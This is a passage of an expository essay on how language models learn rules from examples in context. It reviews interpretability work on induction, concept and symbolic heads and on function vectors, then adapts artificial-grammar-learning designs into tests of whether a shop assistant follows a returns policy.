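The two-symbol generalising circuit uses an induction head. The two-symbol memorising circuit instead averages information about all the pairs in the prompt into one list of numbers, called a task vector, which the last MLP combines with the current symbol. When the researchers patched the task vector from a sequence made with one table into a sequence made with another, the model's predictions followed the first table. This is causal evidence that the task vector determines which table the rest of the network uses.

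Whether the models memorised or generalised depended on the number of training tables. With fewer than about 94, they memorised. Above that number they abruptly formed an induction head and generalised, but up to an estimated 7,000 tables they would gradually return to memorising if trained long enough. The lower threshold depends on how quickly the induction head forms relative to the memorising circuit. When the researchers slowed the induction head's development, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they made memorising easier by telling the model which table was in use, it rose tenfold.

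These numbers apply only to this small network, but the distinction matters for the shop. A language model has probably seen many returns policies in training. If it treats the shop's policy as a clue to which familiar kind of policy applies, it will handle most requests correctly, but it may also grant an exception that most shops allow and this one has left out.

### Copying meanings

The induction heads and n-gram heads described so far match exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads, called concept induction heads, that copy the meaning of a word. When the model copies a word that may span several tokens, such as "windowpane", token induction heads attend to the next token, while concept induction heads attend to the end of the word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word.

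The researchers ablated each set in four open models with about seven or eight billion parameters. In Llama-2-7b, removing the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Removing the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, while the results of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear. Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short piece of Python code in a more compact form with the same meaning instead of copying it exactly.

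Patching showed that the concept heads carry a word's meaning without its language. The researchers recorded these heads' output in Llama-2-7b while it translated a word such as "child" from Spanish into Italian, then inserted that output while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child".

These representations are abstract in that they do not depend on spelling or language, but they are not abstract rules in the strict sense, because they concern a particular meaning rather than a relation between roles. An assistant could use them to connect "final sale" in the policy with "clearance, no returns" in a customer's message, and still refuse the replacement kettle because the message mentions a clearance. Testing a model with reworded requests is therefore not enough to rule out fragment matching, because the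 fragments may be meanings rather than words.

### Turning tokens into variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for abstract rules in the strict sense. They took ABA and ABB, two of the patterns that Marcus and colleagues had played to infants, and filled them with random tokens. A prompt might contain "cat door cat", "sun tax sun" and the unfinished "pen ivy". The correct continuation is "pen", even though "pen" never followed "ivy" in the prompt. Given two examples, Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, completed 95 per cent of such prompts correctly.

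The researchers found evidence for three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly where the match is, not which word it is, so "cat" becomes something like "same as the first".
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third word of each example. They predict that "same as the first" comes next.
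3. In late layers, retrieval heads attend to the first word of the unfinished example and predict "pen".

The researchers tested the first two stages by patching, using a second prompt with the same words in different roles: "door cat cat", "tax sun sun" and "ivy pen". This prompt follows ABB, and its correct continuation is also "pen". If a head carries only words, inserting its output from the second prompt into the first should not affect the answer. If it carries the role "same as the second", the model should now favour "ivy". Patching the proposed heads did make the model favour "ivy". Because "ivy" is not the correct answer to either original prompt, the heads could not have just carried over a finished answer.

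Ablation supported the same conclusion. As the researchers removed the most important heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the least important heads from the same layers had this effect only when they had removed almost all the heads in the model. Symbolic induction heads were also largely distinct from ordinary induction heads, as the scores that identify the two had a correlation of only 0.13. But the abstraction was imperfect, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words.

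Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how the circuit behaves in three smaller models as they are given more examples. Gemma 2-2B completed ABA patterns correctly 17 per cent of the time after one example and 99 per cent after ten. The most important heads stayed largely the same, but their effects became up to eight times stronger. When Wessel patched their outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, accuracy rose to 88 per cent. In prompts with no examples, and so no evidence for either pattern, patching raised the rate of ABA completions from 1 to 56 per cent. The model could complete the same unfinished pair in either pattern, depending on which prompt the patch came from.

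To test transfer inside the network, Wessel also patched the symbolic induction heads alone, using prompts that followed the same rule but shared no words with the target. In Llama 3.1-8B, this worked as well as patching from a prompt with shared words. For ABA with one example, it had 69 per cent of the shared-word patch's effect in Gemma 2-2B and 52 per cent in Qwen 3-4B. Rules are thus independent of their symbols to different degrees in different models.

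The examples seem to activate a circuit that the model had already learned in training. Training would plausibly produce such a circuit for repetition, which is common in text. This doesn't explain what a model does when a rule combines relations in a way that none of its existing circuits handle.

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues had already shown that a small number of attention heads carry a representation of the task for many other tasks that models learn from examples, such as producing antonyms. They added the outputs of these heads to form a function vector, which could make a model perform the task when inserted into a prompt without examples. Yin and Steinhardt concluded from ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) that these heads contribute more to learning from examples than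 induction heads do.

The heads that produce function vectors are largely the same as Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.82. When Wessel added a function vector for ABA to Gemma 2-2B prompts that had no examples, the model followed the pattern 86 per cent of the time. Ablating the retrieval heads cut this to 13 per cent, so the model still needs these later heads to apply the rule that the vector supplies. In translation, function-vector heads have a different role from concept heads. When Feucht and colleagues patched the function-vector heads from one translation prompt into another, the output language changed but the word's meaning did not.

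A task's function vector can change with the format of the prompt, which suggests that it is not the model's abstract concept of the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested seven tasks in four Llama and Qwen models, using open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same task from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had almost nothing in common. The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs were similar for the same task regardless of format. The heads they found were mostly different from those that produce function vectors. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector.

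In one test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt in which "salty" could call for either a French translation or an English antonym, and inserted vectors taken from antonym examples. The table shows the token that gained the most probability and its gain in percentage points.

| Format of the antonym examples | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
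| French, open-ended | "su", part of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector combined the task with the language and layout of its examples. The concept vector was more consistent, but it usually had a smaller effect when the formats matched. Patching between formats still identified the function-vector heads as the main causes of the answers. The main cause of an answer can therefore be a representation that is not fully abstract, even when the model also has a more abstract one. This qualifies the evidence from ABA and ABB. The patches by Yang and colleagues and by Wessel show some independence from particular words, but they could not show independence from format because the layout of words, separators and line breaks never changed.

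Function vectors may not work everywhere either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that they tended to work only when taken from certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. It also reported that attempts to trigger tasks with function vectors in Gemma 3 models failed.

### Neither recitation nor a perfect algorithm

If a model handled variables as a conventional computer program does, its performance would not depend on which tokens filled them. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, using several Llama models and the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue a sequence of random tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on sequences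 made of common words. These sequences are very unlikely to occur in the training data, so the models could not have been reciting them.

However, accuracy fell as tokens became rarer, with a correlation of about −0.7 between accuracy and a measure of rarity across most Pythia models. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tokens shrank early in training, then levelled off, and was about the same in large and small models. Random gaps in the patterns also caused errors. Pythia-12B copied 99.9 per cent of intact ten-token patterns correctly, but only 70.7 per cent when ten unrelated tokens interrupted each occurrence.

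Another task required an abstract rule in the strict sense. The model had to work out from examples which position in a list of four words to copy from, then copy from the same position in a list of new words.

| Position of the word to copy | Pythia-12B, % correct | Llama 3.1-8B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Fourth | 90.1 | 99.1 |

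Neither model did much better at "copy the third word" than choosing one of the four words at random, which would give 25 per cent. Llama 3.1-8B is also the model in which Wessel found the ABA rule to be almost independent of particular words, so representing one abstract relation evidently does not make a model good at others. Endress and his colleagues had found that adults were similarly uneven with repetition and relative pitch.

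Niu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is neither mere memorisation of training data nor a symbolic algorithm. The first claim is well supported. The evidence from rare tokens is weaker support for the second, because a model may represent tokens it has seldom seen too poorly to tell them apart, and then even a perfect copying procedure would fail. The errors with gaps and middle positions are harder to explain this way, because those tests used common words. Niu and colleagues also argued that larger models would have the same limits, but they tested none with more than 12 billion parameters.

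### From a short pattern to a long policy

The patching experiments show that a transformer can at least partly separate a relation from the words that fill it, and use that relation to produce an answer. They do not show that the shop's assistant does this with the returns policy. ABA involves only one relation, sameness, and the answer is always one of the two words in the unfinished example. To decide about the replacement kettle, a model has to connect the replacement with its own delivery date, count the days, and work out that the final-sale condition applied to the original purchase. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wessel tested whether the heads they found can represent roles such as "item", "delivery date" and "terms of sale".

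The shop also states its rule in words, whereas the circuits above respond to examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from short written instructions and compared them with vectors from examples of the same tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of vector came from sets of attention heads that only partly overlapped. Evidence about how a model uses examples may therefore be a poor guide to how it uses an instruction. A policy several pages long is also much more complicated than the short instructions in that study.

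Finding one circuit does not rule out the others. A single model can contain heads that copy tokens, heads that copy meanings and heads that represent roles, so a phrase match might decide one refund request and an abstract relation the next. Ablating heads on a short pattern cannot show which of them will decide a request about a kettle. These experiments explain how a model predicts the next token or word, but many current assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and each step becomes part of the text they process next. They can therefore apply a rule over hundreds of predictions even if no single pass through the network could do so.

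Researchers could still adapt the patching design to a policy. Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle after 45 days, and the model refuses under a 30-day limit but grants the refund under a 60-day limit. Researchers could insert the output of selected heads from the 60-day prompt into the 30-day prompt. If the model then granted the refund, those heads would carry something that affects the decision, but possibly only the verdict "refund". To check, researchers could insert the same output into a 30-day prompt about a kettle that arrived 75 days ago. The model should still refuse if the heads carry the limit, but grant the refund if they carry only the verdict.

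## Turning the laboratory designs into tests of policy-following

Refund requests are awkward to use in an experiment because their words already mean something to a language model, and nobody can say exactly how similar two requests are. A policy about meaningless codes avoids both problems. Suppose the shop's returns desk logs six codes for each case, using only the letters D, F, G, K, L and X. The policy pairs D with F, G with L, and K with X. Codes four, five and six must be the partners of codes one, two and three, in that order, and the assistant has to say whether a log complies.

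The log DGKFLX complies because F, L and X are the partners of D, G and K. DGKFLF breaks the policy because its last code should be X. The policy is a shorter version of the biconditional grammar described earlier, with partners three places apart instead of four, so any bigram or trigram can appear in a compliant log. For example, FLF, which ends the faulty log, also begins the compliant log FLFDGD.

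### Four examples and four test logs

Suppose the prompt contains four compliant logs: DGKFLX, KFLXDG, LKFGXD and FGXDLK. With so few examples, some permitted fragments, such as LF and FLF, are missing by chance. A fragment learner could reject DGKFLF, which contains both, without knowing the policy. Experimenters therefore have to choose test logs based on the examples in the prompt.

The new log DLKFGX has six codes and therefore nine fragments. In the examples, DL occurs once, LK twice, KF three times, FG twice, GX twice, DLK once, LKF once, KFG once and FGX twice. The total is 15, so the chunk strength is 15 ÷ 9, or 1.67.

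The table adds three more test logs. In XDGKFG the last code should be L, and in KDLXKG the fifth should be F. The last three columns are invented for illustration. They assume a fragment learner favours logs with high chunk strength, an exemplar learner favours logs within two codes of an example, and a rule follower favours compliant logs. Each learner accepts 90 per cent of the logs it favours and, through slips, 10 per cent of the others.

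| Test log | Complies | Chunk strength | Codes that differ from the nearest example | Fragment learner accepts (%) | Exemplar learner accepts (%) | Rule follower accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLKFGX | Yes | 1.67 | 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| GKGLXL | Yes | 0.33 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| XDGKFG | No | 1.67 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| KDLXKG | No | 0.33 | 2 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

All three learners accept DLKFGX, the equivalent of an ordinary refund request, but each of the other logs is favoured by only one learner. The fragment and exemplar learners both score 50 per cent overall, so they have to be told apart by which logs they endorse. People have produced two of these patterns with a biconditional grammar. Johnstone and Shanks's memorisers followed fragments, and their editors followed the rule.

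A compliant log always differs from its nearest example in at least two codes, because changing one code means changing its partner, but a violation can differ from an example in only one. KDLXKG differs from KFLXDG in two codes, so an exemplar learner has no more reason to accept it than to accept DLKFGX.

### Reading the answers with a regression

A real model will probably not match any column exactly. Logistic regression estimates how much each property of a log affects the chance that the model accepts it:

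ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃R

Here p is the probability of acceptance, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. C is +½ if the log complies and −½ if it does not. S is +½ for high chunk strength and −½ for low. R is +½ if the log is close to an example and −½ if it is far from all of them. The rule follower's odds of accepting a log are 9 to 1 if the log complies and 1 to 9 if it does not. Compliance therefore multiplies the odds by 81, so b₁ is ln 81, or 4.39, and b₂ and b₃ are zero. For the fragment learner, b₂ is 4.39 and b₁ and b₃ are zero. For the exemplar learner, b₃ is 4.39 and b₁ and b₂ are zero.

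Suppose a model accepts the four logs, in the order of the table, 82, 62, 38 and 18 per cent of the time. The regression gives b₁ = 2, b₂ = 1 and b₃ = 0, so compliance multiplies the odds of acceptance by e², or 7.4, and familiar fragments multiply them by 2.7. The policy affects this model's answers more than fragments do, but the model accepts more violations when they are made of familiar fragments. Its overall score of 72 per cent would not show how much each factor affects its answers.

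Four logs can illustrate the method, but a real test needs several for each of the eight combinations of compliance, chunk strength and resemblance. For example, a learner that accepts a log only if it complies and has familiar fragments would accept just one of the four, DLKFGX. The regression would then give equal weight to all three properties, even though the learner ignored resemblance. Adding a fifth log, XDGKFL, would reveal the error. It complies, has a chunk strength of 1.78 and differs from every example in all six codes, so this learner would accept it and an exemplar learner would reject it.

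Dienes and Altmann (2003), in *Measuring learning using an untrained control group*, suggest fitting a logistic regression to each participant and then comparing the results across participants. For language models, this would mean a separate regression for each model and each version of the prompt. Dienes and Altmann also warn that a regression can only distinguish theories that the experimenter has thought of, since the real basis for the answers may only be correlated with a variable in the equation. The four test logs contain such a correlation, because the two that are close to an example begin with D and K, which also begin examples, while the two distant ones begin with G and X, which do not. A high b₃ might therefore mean only that the model's answers depend on the first code.

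A high b₁ also needs careful interpretation. Timmermans and Cleeremans found that a simple recurrent network could reproduce the apparent rule use of people trained on a biconditional grammar. A learner can pass with knowledge tied to particular letters, so the experimenter also has to change the letters.

### Changing the symbols and the source of the rule

Examples written in the old letters can't show which new letters are partners, so a transfer test has to state the new pairs. The prompt might say that B now goes with M, H with R, and C with T, without saying where the partners belong. BHCMRT then follows the pattern of the examples, while BHCTRM has the right partners in reverse order. A model that accepts the first and rejects the second may have taken the order from the examples, or it may default to keeping lists in the same order. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations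 with a second set of prompts whose examples use the reverse order. If the model takes the order from the examples, it should now accept BHCTRM and reject BHCMRT.

The prompt can also state the rule without giving any examples. Chunk strength and resemblance are then measured against logs that the model has never seen, so b₂ and b₃ should be close to zero. If they are not, the test logs differ in some way that the experimenter has overlooked. But the wording of the rule also supplies fragments. A model that has just read "G with L" might accept GKGLXL because it contains GL.

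If the prompt contains only examples, many rules may fit them. In the four example logs above, every code appears exactly once. A model that took this to be the rule would accept DLKFGX and reject the other three test logs, which each repeat a code. It would score 75 per cent by following a reasonable but wrong abstract rule. The experimenter should therefore include an example with repeated codes, such as FLFDGD, and recalculate the chunk strengths.

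A prompt containing both the rule and the examples is best compared with one containing the rule alone. If adding examples raises b₂ or b₃, the examples have made the model rely more on surface resemblance, even though the rule was in the prompt.

Finally, the written rule can contradict the examples. Suppose the rule requires partners in reverse order, but the examples keep the original order. DLKFGX fits the examples and DLKXGF fits the rule, so the model's answer shows which it relied on. The prompt must specify which takes priority, because otherwise neither answer is a mistake.

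### What to compare the answers with

A model may prefer some logs before it has read any policy. The untrained students in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* had such preferences too, which is why Rolf Reber and Pierre Perruchet advised against subtracting an untrained group's score. These students avoided strings with doubled letters, possibly because a doubled letter seemed too obvious to be the hidden regularity, while students who had studied grammatical strings did not. In the second experiment, four groups judged the same strings after different preparation:

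| What the students studied | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|
| No strings | 48.8 |
| Random strings | 59.2 |
| Grammatical strings with their letters shuffled | 53.9 |
| Grammatical strings | 55.3 |

The students who had studied grammatical strings seem to have learned something when they are compared with the untrained group. But they show no reliable advantage over either of the other two groups, and the students who had studied random strings scored highest, so the conclusion depends on which control group is used.

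Dienes and Altmann replied that learning replaces one set of biases with another, and that an untrained group shows which biases people started with. Perruchet and Reber (2003), in *Why untrained control groups provide invalid baselines*, answered with an invented grammar in which the middle letter of a three-letter string must be T or L. People who know nothing about this rule but avoid doubled letters score 40 per cent on one test. After the experimenter swaps a few letters that are irrelevant to the rule, the same people score 50 or 60 per cent. If trained people no longer avoid doubled letters, subtracting the untrained group's score from theirs can make them appear to have learned, or to have got worse, when they know nothing about the middle letter.

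Both sides accept that training changes people's biases. An untrained group is therefore useful for finding biases in the test items, as Dienes and Altmann say, but its score is a poor baseline to subtract from the trained group's. For a language model, the experimenter can easily run the test with no policy in the prompt and then with scrambled examples. The four test logs would need both checks, because a model that tended to reject repeated codes would get three of them right without any policy.

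Redington and Chater proposed a crossover design that Perruchet and Reber considered more elegant than their own solution. Half the prompts contain the original policy and half contain its reverse-order version. Every test log complies with one policy and violates the other. If a model accepts a log 80 per cent of the time under the policy the log complies with and 60 per cent under the other (illustrative figures), the policy accounts for the 20-point difference. Any general tendency to accept the log affects both figures. The test would still need to balance fragments, because each policy would come with its own examples.

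### Lessons from animal studies

Researchers who test animals can't ask them what they noticed, so everything depends on the choice of test items. Beckers, Berwick and colleagues (2017), in *What do animals learn in artificial grammar studies?*, examined 11 experiments on birds, monkeys and chimpanzees that had led researchers to claim or suggest rule learning. In all 11, the grammatical test sounds resembled the training sounds more than the ungrammatical ones did. They checked four kinds of overlap:

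- whether a training item contains the whole test item
- how long a run of sounds the two share
- whether they begin in the same way
- how many sounds match when one item slides along the other to the best position

In one experiment, zebra finches learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. They then responded to ABAB and BABA and mostly ignored AABB and BBAA. The original researchers inferred that the birds were attending to immediate repeats, which would be a simple abstract rule. Beckers and colleagues pointed out that ABAB and BABA begin with the rewarded sounds ABA and BAB, while AABB and BBAA begin with the unrewarded AAB and BBA. A bird that remembered the first three sounds would behave in the same way. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and Beckers and colleagues presented theirs only as an alternative.

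The code logs fail the second check. The compliant log, DLKFGX, shares a run of five codes (LKFGX) with an example, while the non-compliant log, XDGKFG, shares at most four (DGKF). Although the two logs' pairs and triples are equally familiar, a learner that stored longer fragments could prefer the compliant log without knowing the policy. The experimenter should look for compliant logs that share shorter runs with the examples.

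Beckers and colleagues also recommend writing down, before the experiment, how each explanation predicts the animal will respond to each item, as the table of predictions does for the code logs. They also suggest including a neutral item that resembles nothing from training. This would help when a prompt contains both compliant and faulty examples. The model may reject a test log because the log resembles the faulty examples, or merely because it doesn't resemble the compliant ones. If the model also rejects a neutral log, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

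### Software for balancing the logs

Finding suitable logs by hand is slow. Bailey and Pothos (2008), in *AGL StimSelect*, describe a program that selects training and test strings together, so that grammaticality, chunk strength and similarity vary independently as far as the grammar allows. It measures the strength of each fragment as F ÷ (F + E), where F is how often the fragment occurs in training and E is roughly the average count for fragments of that length. A fragment of average frequency scores 0.5 however many examples there are, so scores can be compared between prompts with four examples and prompts with forty.

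Beckers and colleagues have released a free program, aglcheck, that calculates their measures of overlap from finite-state grammars. The code policy can be written as such a grammar, but the grammar needs 302 states because they must record the first three codes. It would be easier to write a short script that lists all 216 compliant logs and calculates the measures directly.

The gap between nearby and distant test logs depends on the similarity measure. By default, Bailey and Pothos's program adds up the edits that turn one string into another, with a weight of 1 for replacing a letter and 0.7 for inserting or deleting one. By that measure, the two nearby test logs are 1.4 and 2.0 from the closest example, and the two distant ones are both 2.4. The order is the same as before, but the gap is much smaller because shifting a log by one place adds little to the distance. If a model aligns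 logs flexibly, these items would hardly test whether it uses exemplars.

Perfect balance is not always possible. In *Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments*, Trotter, Monaghan and colleagues (2019) propose treating confounds as variables to measure across many studies, and set out a way to do this with 78 studies of people and other animals. An experimenter with a language model can apply the idea within one project by generating thousands of logs that differ in repeats, openings and shared runs, and adding each feature to the regression. This works only if the features vary separately. If every compliant log also had a familiar opening, the regression could not separate the effect of compliance from the effect of the opening, however many logs it included.

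### What is different about a model

The model may receive the six letters DGKFLX as three tokens, such as DG, K and FLX, and another log may be split differently. Some partner letters would then be hidden inside larger tokens, and chunk strength calculated from letters would not describe the model's input. Putting spaces between the codes usually helps, but the experimenter should check the actual tokens and calculate fragments from those.

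The examples also stay in the prompt during the test, so the finding that memorisers ignored whole-string resemblance may not carry over to models. A model may give more weight to the last example, so experimenters should shuffle the examples for each prompt. Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because each test log can go into a fresh copy of the prompt, which prevents the model from learning about the policy from earlier test logs.

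The pairs D–F, G–L and K–X come from published experiments and may be in a model's training data, so a test should draw new pairs at random for each prompt. Even with new letters, the relation is probably familiar from the many puzzles in which the second half of a string mirrors or encodes the first. Some versions of the policy should therefore use a less natural arrangement, for example one that makes code four the partner of code two, code five the partner of code three and code six the partner of code one.

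A model that writes "D needs F, G needs L, K needs X" before it answers has split one difficult judgement into three easy ones. The test should allow this if the shop's assistant will reason this way at work. To learn what the model does in a single step, the experimenter should ask for an immediate yes or no. Results from the two conditions should be reported separately because they measure different things.

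A model's answers to the same question can vary when software picks its tokens partly at random. Asking about XDGKFG 500 times gives a precise acceptance rate for one log in one prompt, but the answers can't be treated like answers from 500 people. They also don't show how the model would handle other violations or other wordings of the policy. Using the 500 questions on different logs and prompts would be more informative. The analysis should then treat answers about the same log as related, because treating them as independent would make the results look much more certain than they are.

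Models may also be biased towards one answer. For example, two hypothetical models could both score 70 per cent on a test in which half the logs comply. The first accepts 95 per cent of the compliant logs and 55 per cent of the violations, while the second accepts 45 per cent of the compliant logs and 5 per cent of the violations. In a regression on compliance alone, both have a b₁ of 2.74, so they are equally sensitive to the policy. They differ only in their bias towards accepting logs, with a b₀ of +1.57 for the first and −1.57 for the second. The experimenter can avoid this bias by showing XDGKFL and XDGKFG side by side and asking which complies, provided that each comes first half the time. The shop still needs to know b₀, because the first model would approve most of the refunds it should refuse, and the second would refuse most of those it should approve.

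## What models infer from examples alone

A language model whose prompt contains examples but no stated rule is in much the same position as Reber's participants. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, used such prompts to repeat three psychology experiments previously run on people. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (a general model from 2024) and o3-mini (a smaller one from early 2025 that reasons in text before it answers), with o3-mini set to a low level of reasoning. Unlike the table of test logs, none of the three experiments balances fragments against whole-item resemblance, so we have to work out which explanations each result allows.

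### Plurals for invented nouns

Kathryn Schuler and colleagues taught people nine invented nouns. Some took the plural ending -ka, so that "mawg" became "mawgka", and each of the others had its own ending, such as -po or -lee. The first version of the language had five regular nouns and four exceptions, and the second had three regular nouns and six exceptions. The regular nouns were also the most frequent, so -ka appeared on 37 of the 49 plurals in the first version and 29 in the second. Learners then had to form the plurals of six new nouns, such as "norg".

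Ma and Xu put the nouns into short English stories and asked the models to fill in the blanks. The table shows how often each group of learners used -ka for the new nouns.

| Learner | Five regular nouns (%) | Three regular nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| Children | 91.7 | 16.9 |
| o3-mini | 75.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Share of studied plurals with -ka | 75.5 | 59.2 |

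The children's behaviour looked most like rule-following, because they nearly always used -ka when most nouns took it and seldom used it otherwise. Ma and Xu conclude that o3-mini, like the adults, reproduced the probabilities in its input, while GPT-4o responded to the number of regular nouns.

The averages for o3-mini are misleading, though. As with the adults, some runs used -ka consistently and others used it rarely or never. A run that reproduced the probabilities would have used -ka for about three nouns in four. If three runs in four always used -ka and the rest never did, the average would be the same, but no single run would be matching probabilities. The split suggests that o3-mini settled on a general rule for plurals in only some runs.

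Ma and Xu also asked the models how they had chosen their answers. o3-mini named -ka as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs with five regular nouns, and in 7 of 15 with three. GPT-4o never named it. With three regular nouns, o3-mini tended to use -ka more often in the runs where it recognised the pattern. That fits the idea that it had learned a rule, but the questions came at the end of the same conversation, so the model could have been describing the answers it had just given.

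GPT-4o's results are harder to explain. With three regular nouns it almost never used -ka, although -ka was by far the most common ending. It may have chosen endings by resemblance. The new noun "daffin", for example, looks like "daygin", which was an exception in both versions. Testing this would require checking which ending each new noun received, not just how often GPT-4o used -ka. The 15 runs also amount to fewer than 15 independent observations, because they used only three orderings of the stories, with five runs each, and Ma and Xu had set GPT-4o to choose its most probable token every time.

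### Rejecting almost every sentence

The next experiment, by Virginia Valian and Seana Coulson, used sentences made of two phrases, each a marker followed by a content word. The marker "alt" goes with one set of content words, including "deech" and "tasp", and "erd" goes with another, including "hift" and "ghope", so both "alt deech erd hift" and "erd hift alt deech" are grammatical. Learners studied 24 grammatical sentences and then, without feedback, judged 96 test sentences, half of which were grammatical.

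People almost never accepted sentences with misplaced markers or content words, but they often accepted mismatches such as "alt hift erd ghope". In the two-marker version, they accepted 5.3 of the 6 mismatched sentences in the first quarter of the test and 1.6 in the last. In the four-marker version, where each marker occurred less often, the number fell only from 4.7 to 3.7.

Ma and Xu found a very different pattern in the models. Neither model accepted any ungrammatical sentences. GPT-4o accepted about 60 per cent of the grammatical ones, which gave it an overall score of about 80 per cent, similar to people's. But o3-mini rejected nearly everything, so it scored only about 50 per cent.

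A learner who relied on fragments could have got every answer right if the study sentences covered all 24 legal pairs of neighbouring words. Every violation in the test contains at least one illegal pair, so the learner could reject any sentence with an unfamiliar pair and accept the rest. GPT-4o's answers look like those of a cautious fragment learner. When Ma and Xu questioned it, it described the two kinds of word and part of their order but did not identify which marker went with which content words. Yet it had rejected all the mismatches, so either its judgements drew on knowledge missing from its account or it rejected those sentences for some other reason.

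By its own account, o3-mini compared whole sentences. In one run it wrote that "a 'correct' sentence must match one of the examples", and in another that it had not derived any precise rules. An exemplar learner behaves like this if similarity falls steeply with distance. With c at 5 in the exponential formula, a sentence that differs from an example by one word has a similarity of only 0.007. A shop assistant who worked this way would refuse any refund request that did not exactly match an earlier one.

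However, o3-mini may still have learned something more general. It corrected nearly all the faulty sentences when Ma and Xu asked it to, though it did so by referring to particular examples. Their prompt also never mentioned that half of the test sentences were correct, or that a correct sentence could be new, so o3-mini could have taken "correct in this artificial language" to mean an exact match with an example. This may be an extreme case of the bias towards rejection described in the last section, and a test that presented two sentences side by side would have reduced that bias.

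### Strings with one wrong letter

In the third experiment, the prompt did state that half the items were grammatical, and the models received feedback after every answer. Under these conditions o3-mini improved steadily, which supports the view that its earlier rejections depended on how it interpreted the question.

The design came from *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2020), which used two finite-state grammars. Grammar A has four letters and is easier than grammar B, which has five. People judged 480 strings, half of which contained one wrong letter. Their accuracy rose, although none could report any of the rules afterwards. Ma and Xu gave GPT-4o and o3-mini 120 strings. Both models improved from block to block and did better on grammar A, as people had. GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate than o3-mini.

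These results don't show that the models learned the grammars, because one wrong letter also changes many of a string's short fragments. XXVJ, a grammatical string, has five fragments of two or three letters. Its ungrammatical partner, XXTJ, keeps only one of them, XX. Between MVRVV and MXRVV, the wrong letter changes four of the seven fragments. Some of the new fragments may be legal elsewhere in the grammar, but on average the fragments in ungrammatical strings will be less familiar. A learner that tracked these fragments could therefore improve with practice, and would probably find the simpler grammar easier.

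The questions after the test were also about fragments: which letters tend to come first or last, which cannot occur twice in a row, and what tends to follow X or XT. Correct answers would show that a model knew about positions and neighbouring letters, but it could give them without representing the network.

Alamia and colleagues had also used two grammars with paired letters, which Ma and Xu did not repeat. P pairs with T, for example, and N with H. In one grammar the partners appear in the same order, as in PPNTTH, and in the other in reverse, as in PPNHTT. People scored above chance on both. Only three people in each group could state the rule, and only they could find the wrong letter in new faulty strings. Memorised fragments could still help to detect some violations of these grammars. When the order is reversed, the two middle letters are always partners, so a pair such as PH there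 reveals a violation.

### An unwanted kettle

A simpler design, the partial exposure test, uses a single new case to distinguish learning a rule from relying on resemblance to the examples. Ishita Dasgupta, Erin Grant and Tom Griffiths introduced it in 2022. Each item has two features, and the learner sees three of the four possible combinations: AX, AW and BW. Items with A have one label and items with B have another. The learner must then label BX.

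Suppose the shop's prompt shows a refund for a faulty kettle (AX), a refund for a faulty lamp (AW) and a refusal for an unwanted lamp (BW). A customer then asks to return an unwanted kettle (BX). An assistant that has inferred that only faulty items are refunded will refuse, but one that compares whole cases will have equal grounds for either answer, because the request shares one feature with the faulty kettle, which was refunded, and one with the unwanted lamp, which was refused.

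The exemplar learner's answers need not split evenly. With c at 1, the two closest cases each have a similarity of 0.368, and the faulty lamp, which differs in both features, adds 0.135 towards a refund, so the assistant would choose a refund 58 per cent of the time. If the unwanted lamp appeared twice, making both verdicts equally common, the figure would fall to 41 per cent. In either case, a strong preference for refusal would point to a rule.

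The test cannot separate fragment learning from exemplar learning. "Unwanted" occurred with a refusal and "kettle" with a refund, so a fragment learner would also have evidence for both answers. The rule being tested, "go by this feature and ignore the other", is also not abstract in the strict sense, because it concerns particular features.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the test on small transformers trained on artificial data. When the models had stored the three combinations in their weights during training, they always followed the rule. When the combinations appeared only in the prompt, the models chose the two labels equally often, as an exemplar learner would. Making the models larger did not change this, but training them on sequences that required the rule did.

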